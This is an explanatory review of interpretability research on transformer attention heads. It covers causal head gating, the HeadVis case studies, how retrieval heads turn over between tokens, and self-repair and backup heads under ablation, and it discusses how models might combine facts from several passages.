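*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) assigns roles by a head's effect on a task, without looking at where the head attends. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). An optimiser adjusts all the gates together to make the correct answers as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Helpful heads end up with gates near 1 and harmful heads with gates near 0.

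The gate of an irrelevant head could end up anywhere, because it doesn't affect the answers. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, with a slight pressure upwards and then with a slight pressure downwards. They minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term falls as the correct answers $y$ become more probable. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that rises with the gate $G_h$, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates up and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them down. The results are two gates for each head, $G^+$ and $G^-$. Here are three imaginary heads:

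| | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Head C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Head A stays on despite the downward pressure, so it is necessary for the task. Head B stays off despite the upward pressure, and head C turns on or off according to the pressure.

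Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ablations confirmed the labels, since switching off facilitating heads made the correct answer less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads had little effect. About a quarter of heads facilitated syntax and common-sense tasks, and about half facilitated mathematics tasks.

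The labels were much less stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times from different random starts. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Heads that facilitate in every run | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Redundancy could explain much of this. If two heads copy the same word and the model needs only one of them, the random start determines which one the downward pressure switches off. Their labels then swap between runs even though both heads do the same thing every time. Whether a head is "facilitating" in this sense therefore depends on the whole group of heads.

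Redundancy explains less well why some heads help in one run and harm in another. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one run and 57.2% interfered in at least one, so at least 29% did both. Some of this overlap may be noise from fitting hundreds of gates at once. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

They also developed a contrastive version, which is closer to the kind of test needed for retrieval and synthesis. They presented six simple word tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, either with an instruction or with ten examples. They then used five of the tasks to fit gates that preserved performance with one kind of prompt and destroyed it with the other, and tested the gates on the sixth.

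When the sixth task was forming plurals, the gates that targeted instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to zero with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. The gates that targeted examples lowered it to zero with examples, but also to 21% with an instruction. The separation was clear in both directions for only two of the six tasks, translating into French and forming past tenses. So the two abilities depend on some different heads, though the degree of separation varies with the task. Nam and colleagues did not test long documents, but researchers could fit gates in the same way to preserve accuracy on questions that need one passage and eliminate it on questions that need two, then do the reverse.

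### What heads do outside the test

Anthropic researchers built a tool for examining what a head does across a broad range of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and concluded that a head's behaviour on such text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

One of their case studies is a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. In that work, when the model was about to answer, the head attended to the correct option and copied its label. But none of the passages where Luger and colleagues found the head most active was a multiple-choice question. The passages included a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers.

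To find out what these cases had in common, they broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that each correspond to something recognisable. In every case, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a feature for "this content is relevant" in the earlier text with a feature for "about to produce such content" at the current position. The relevant content was the correct answer in multiple-choice questions and something else in other texts, where the features also differed.

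Those features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix, $W_K$, maps them close together. The head may therefore follow one general rule of copying whatever the model has already marked as relevant to what comes next. Luger and colleagues lean towards this view but are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they don't yet have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

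If other components have already marked the answer when this head reads it, "answer selection" is a misleading name. Disabling the head would still harm multiple-choice performance. The same could be true of a head that seems to select evidence or combine facts.

Another head does seem to have several roles. Earlier work had found that it helps calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's activity. Even after identifying them, Luger and colleagues could not predict the details. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

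These case studies cover only a few heads, so they can't show how common either pattern is. Luger and colleagues also say that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less, and those are the heads that matter most here. Testing them should now be easier, because the interpretability site Neuronpedia offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

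### Different heads for each token

Lin and colleagues also measured how quickly the heads that copy from a needle change from one token to the next. For neighbouring steps, they divided the number of heads active at both by the number active at one or both. The average was 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.51 in the other four models. The Llama model had an average of 13 active heads at each step, so an overlap of 0.28 means that only about six stay active from one step to the next.

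The all-or-nothing rule somewhat exaggerates the turnover. If a head goes from attending slightly more to the right token than to another token to attending slightly less, it no longer counts, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

The needle in these tests was "The magic word is", followed by a random string of letters and digits. As Lin and colleagues disabled more of the heads that were copying at each step, other heads started to copy. At the peak, these included about five to seven of the top 20 heads in the fixed ranking. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled.

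They repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Here a head's score at each step is the share of its attention that falls on the supporting facts, ignoring the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{facts}}a_i}{\sum_{j\notin\text{first, recent}}a_j}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, 0.10 to recent tokens, 0.15 to the supporting facts and 0.05 to everything else. The score leaves out the first token and recent tokens, so it is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Disabling the heads with high scores at each step again did much more harm than disabling the same number from a fixed list or at random. This result is less open to the objection that the selection used the answer, because the score doesn't depend on the token the model produces. But it reveals little about whether these heads combine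 facts, since losing any one fact can spoil the answer.

Averaging a score over many examples hides these differences between steps. Suppose one head copies only numbers and another copies only words, and each has an average retrieval score of 0.5. Both count as retrieval heads, but in "7:40 from pier 3", disabling the first would lose the time and disabling the second would lose "pier". A head that copies only amounts of money could fall below the usual cut-off of 0.1 and still be essential for a financial report. So the changing sets don't rule out single roles, because each head might have one narrow role that matters only for some tokens.

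Some evidence suggests that the changes follow a pattern. The model's final internal state at one step correlated at 0.93 with the heads' retrieval scores at the next. However, all the answers had the same format, so position within the answer may explain much of this correlation.

Fixed lists still work quite well in practice. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of a text the model could read while it answered HotpotQA questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads again at each retrieval gave an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a fixed list. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed list scored higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.50. In the other three models, the difference was less than 0.02.

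### When other components compensate

The main way to test a head's role is ablation, which means removing the head and measuring the effect, but the rest of the model may compensate. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small is given sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". Three heads normally help to write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

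Disabling only the three main heads or only their backups has little visible effect, so testing either group alone would miss its importance. Gong and colleagues therefore disable each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. In a random pair of one known backup and one other head, their method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Their method's figure fell to 40% when they instead started by removing three unrelated heads that did similar damage when disabled, so the backups are specific to the three main heads.

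Self-repair is less dramatic in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of single heads with their output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. If it falls by 0.9, the self-repair is −0.4, which means that later components also work less well. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage".

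Researchers found self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly makes up for a removed head, for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the final vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges the other components' contributions, which often favour the same word as the removed head. In that case, no other component has taken over the head's function.

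Some components may also seem to step in when they have really just stopped pushing the other way. *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the likeliest word, and do so less after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal. They then varied this signal from its normal strength ($\lambda=1$) through zero to its reverse ($\lambda=-1$). The contribution of another component was roughly a straight line:

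$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

For example, a component whose own contribution is 1 and whose $\gamma$ is −3 lowers the score of the correct verdict by 2 in the normal model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. A single ablation would make it look as if the component had switched on. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

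Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit. Seven followed the same rule and opposed the main heads in the intact model. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the backups as dormant. Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence concerns one true-or-false task and components smaller than a head, so it's unclear how far it applies to retrieval heads. On either account, the damage from ablating a head is a poor measure of what that head normally contributes.

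Compensation could even produce a false dissociation. If the synthesis heads had backups and the retrieval heads didn't, disabling the synthesis heads would seem harmless. Researchers could check for this by disabling, say, the insight heads and using Gong and colleagues' method to see which other heads become more important.

### Joint effects and broken inputs

Some heads matter mainly in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested pairs of heads in the same GPT-2 circuit and found three heads that had almost no detectable effect when removed individually but contributed in pairs. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the model's weights to group heads whose outputs fit one another's inputs. One group contained all five known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. Removing the whole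 group reduced GPT-2 small's ability to copy from its input by 94.7%.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) measured how much of the damage from an ablation comes from the unusual replacement value, an effect it calls "spoofing". To reduce this effect, it replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the text, so any extra damage from using zero or an average must come from spoofing. In the paper's tests, spoofing accounted for most of the damage measured with these older methods. Disabling random heads as a control may not fully correct for spoofing, since the chosen heads could have larger outputs and disabling them could disturb later layers more.

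### Synthesis without synthesis heads

Suppose a model has to warn a traveller that the first train arrives at 7:55, too late for the 7:40 ferry. One ordinary retrieval head could copy the ferry time to the current token and another could copy the train time. An MLP could then compare the two. Disabling either head would prevent the warning, even though neither head had combined the two times.

The comparison needs something like an MLP because deciding whether one time is later than another takes a nonlinear step, and a head with fixed attention weights can only add up what it reads. But attention can also help combine facts, because a fact that one head retrieves can determine where a later head attends.

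Some indirect evidence suggests that MLPs do much of this work. They made up only about 4% of the components that Li and Subramani tested in Llama-3.2-3B, but up to 41% of the sets that mattered for a task. Individual MLP neurons were much more specific to a task than heads or whole MLP blocks. Disabling a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task far more than disabling another task's neurons. However, a whole MLP block does more computation than a single head, and none of the six tasks required the model to combine passages from a long text.

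The model could also gather information at an intermediate token before it starts to answer. Luger and colleagues found a clear example in a text about a trip to Zambia. One head read the name of a Zambian charity and wrote information about Zambia at the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A later head responded to this stored information, attending strongly to that "a" from the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

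The later head's attention therefore depended on two places that the text mentioned far apart, even though the word it attended to concerned neither of them. A score based on attention to the supporting passages would miss this head. The example shows that the storage and reading needed to answer questions about several documents in this way occur in a real model, but it doesn't show that models answer such questions this way.

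The most direct evidence is for a third route, in which the model writes down partial results and reads them back. In the counting study by Shan and colleagues, models that had listed the records could still give the total after losing access to the original records, but mostly failed after losing access to the list. When a model works this way, a head that seems to draw on many passages may only be reading the partial results the model has written.
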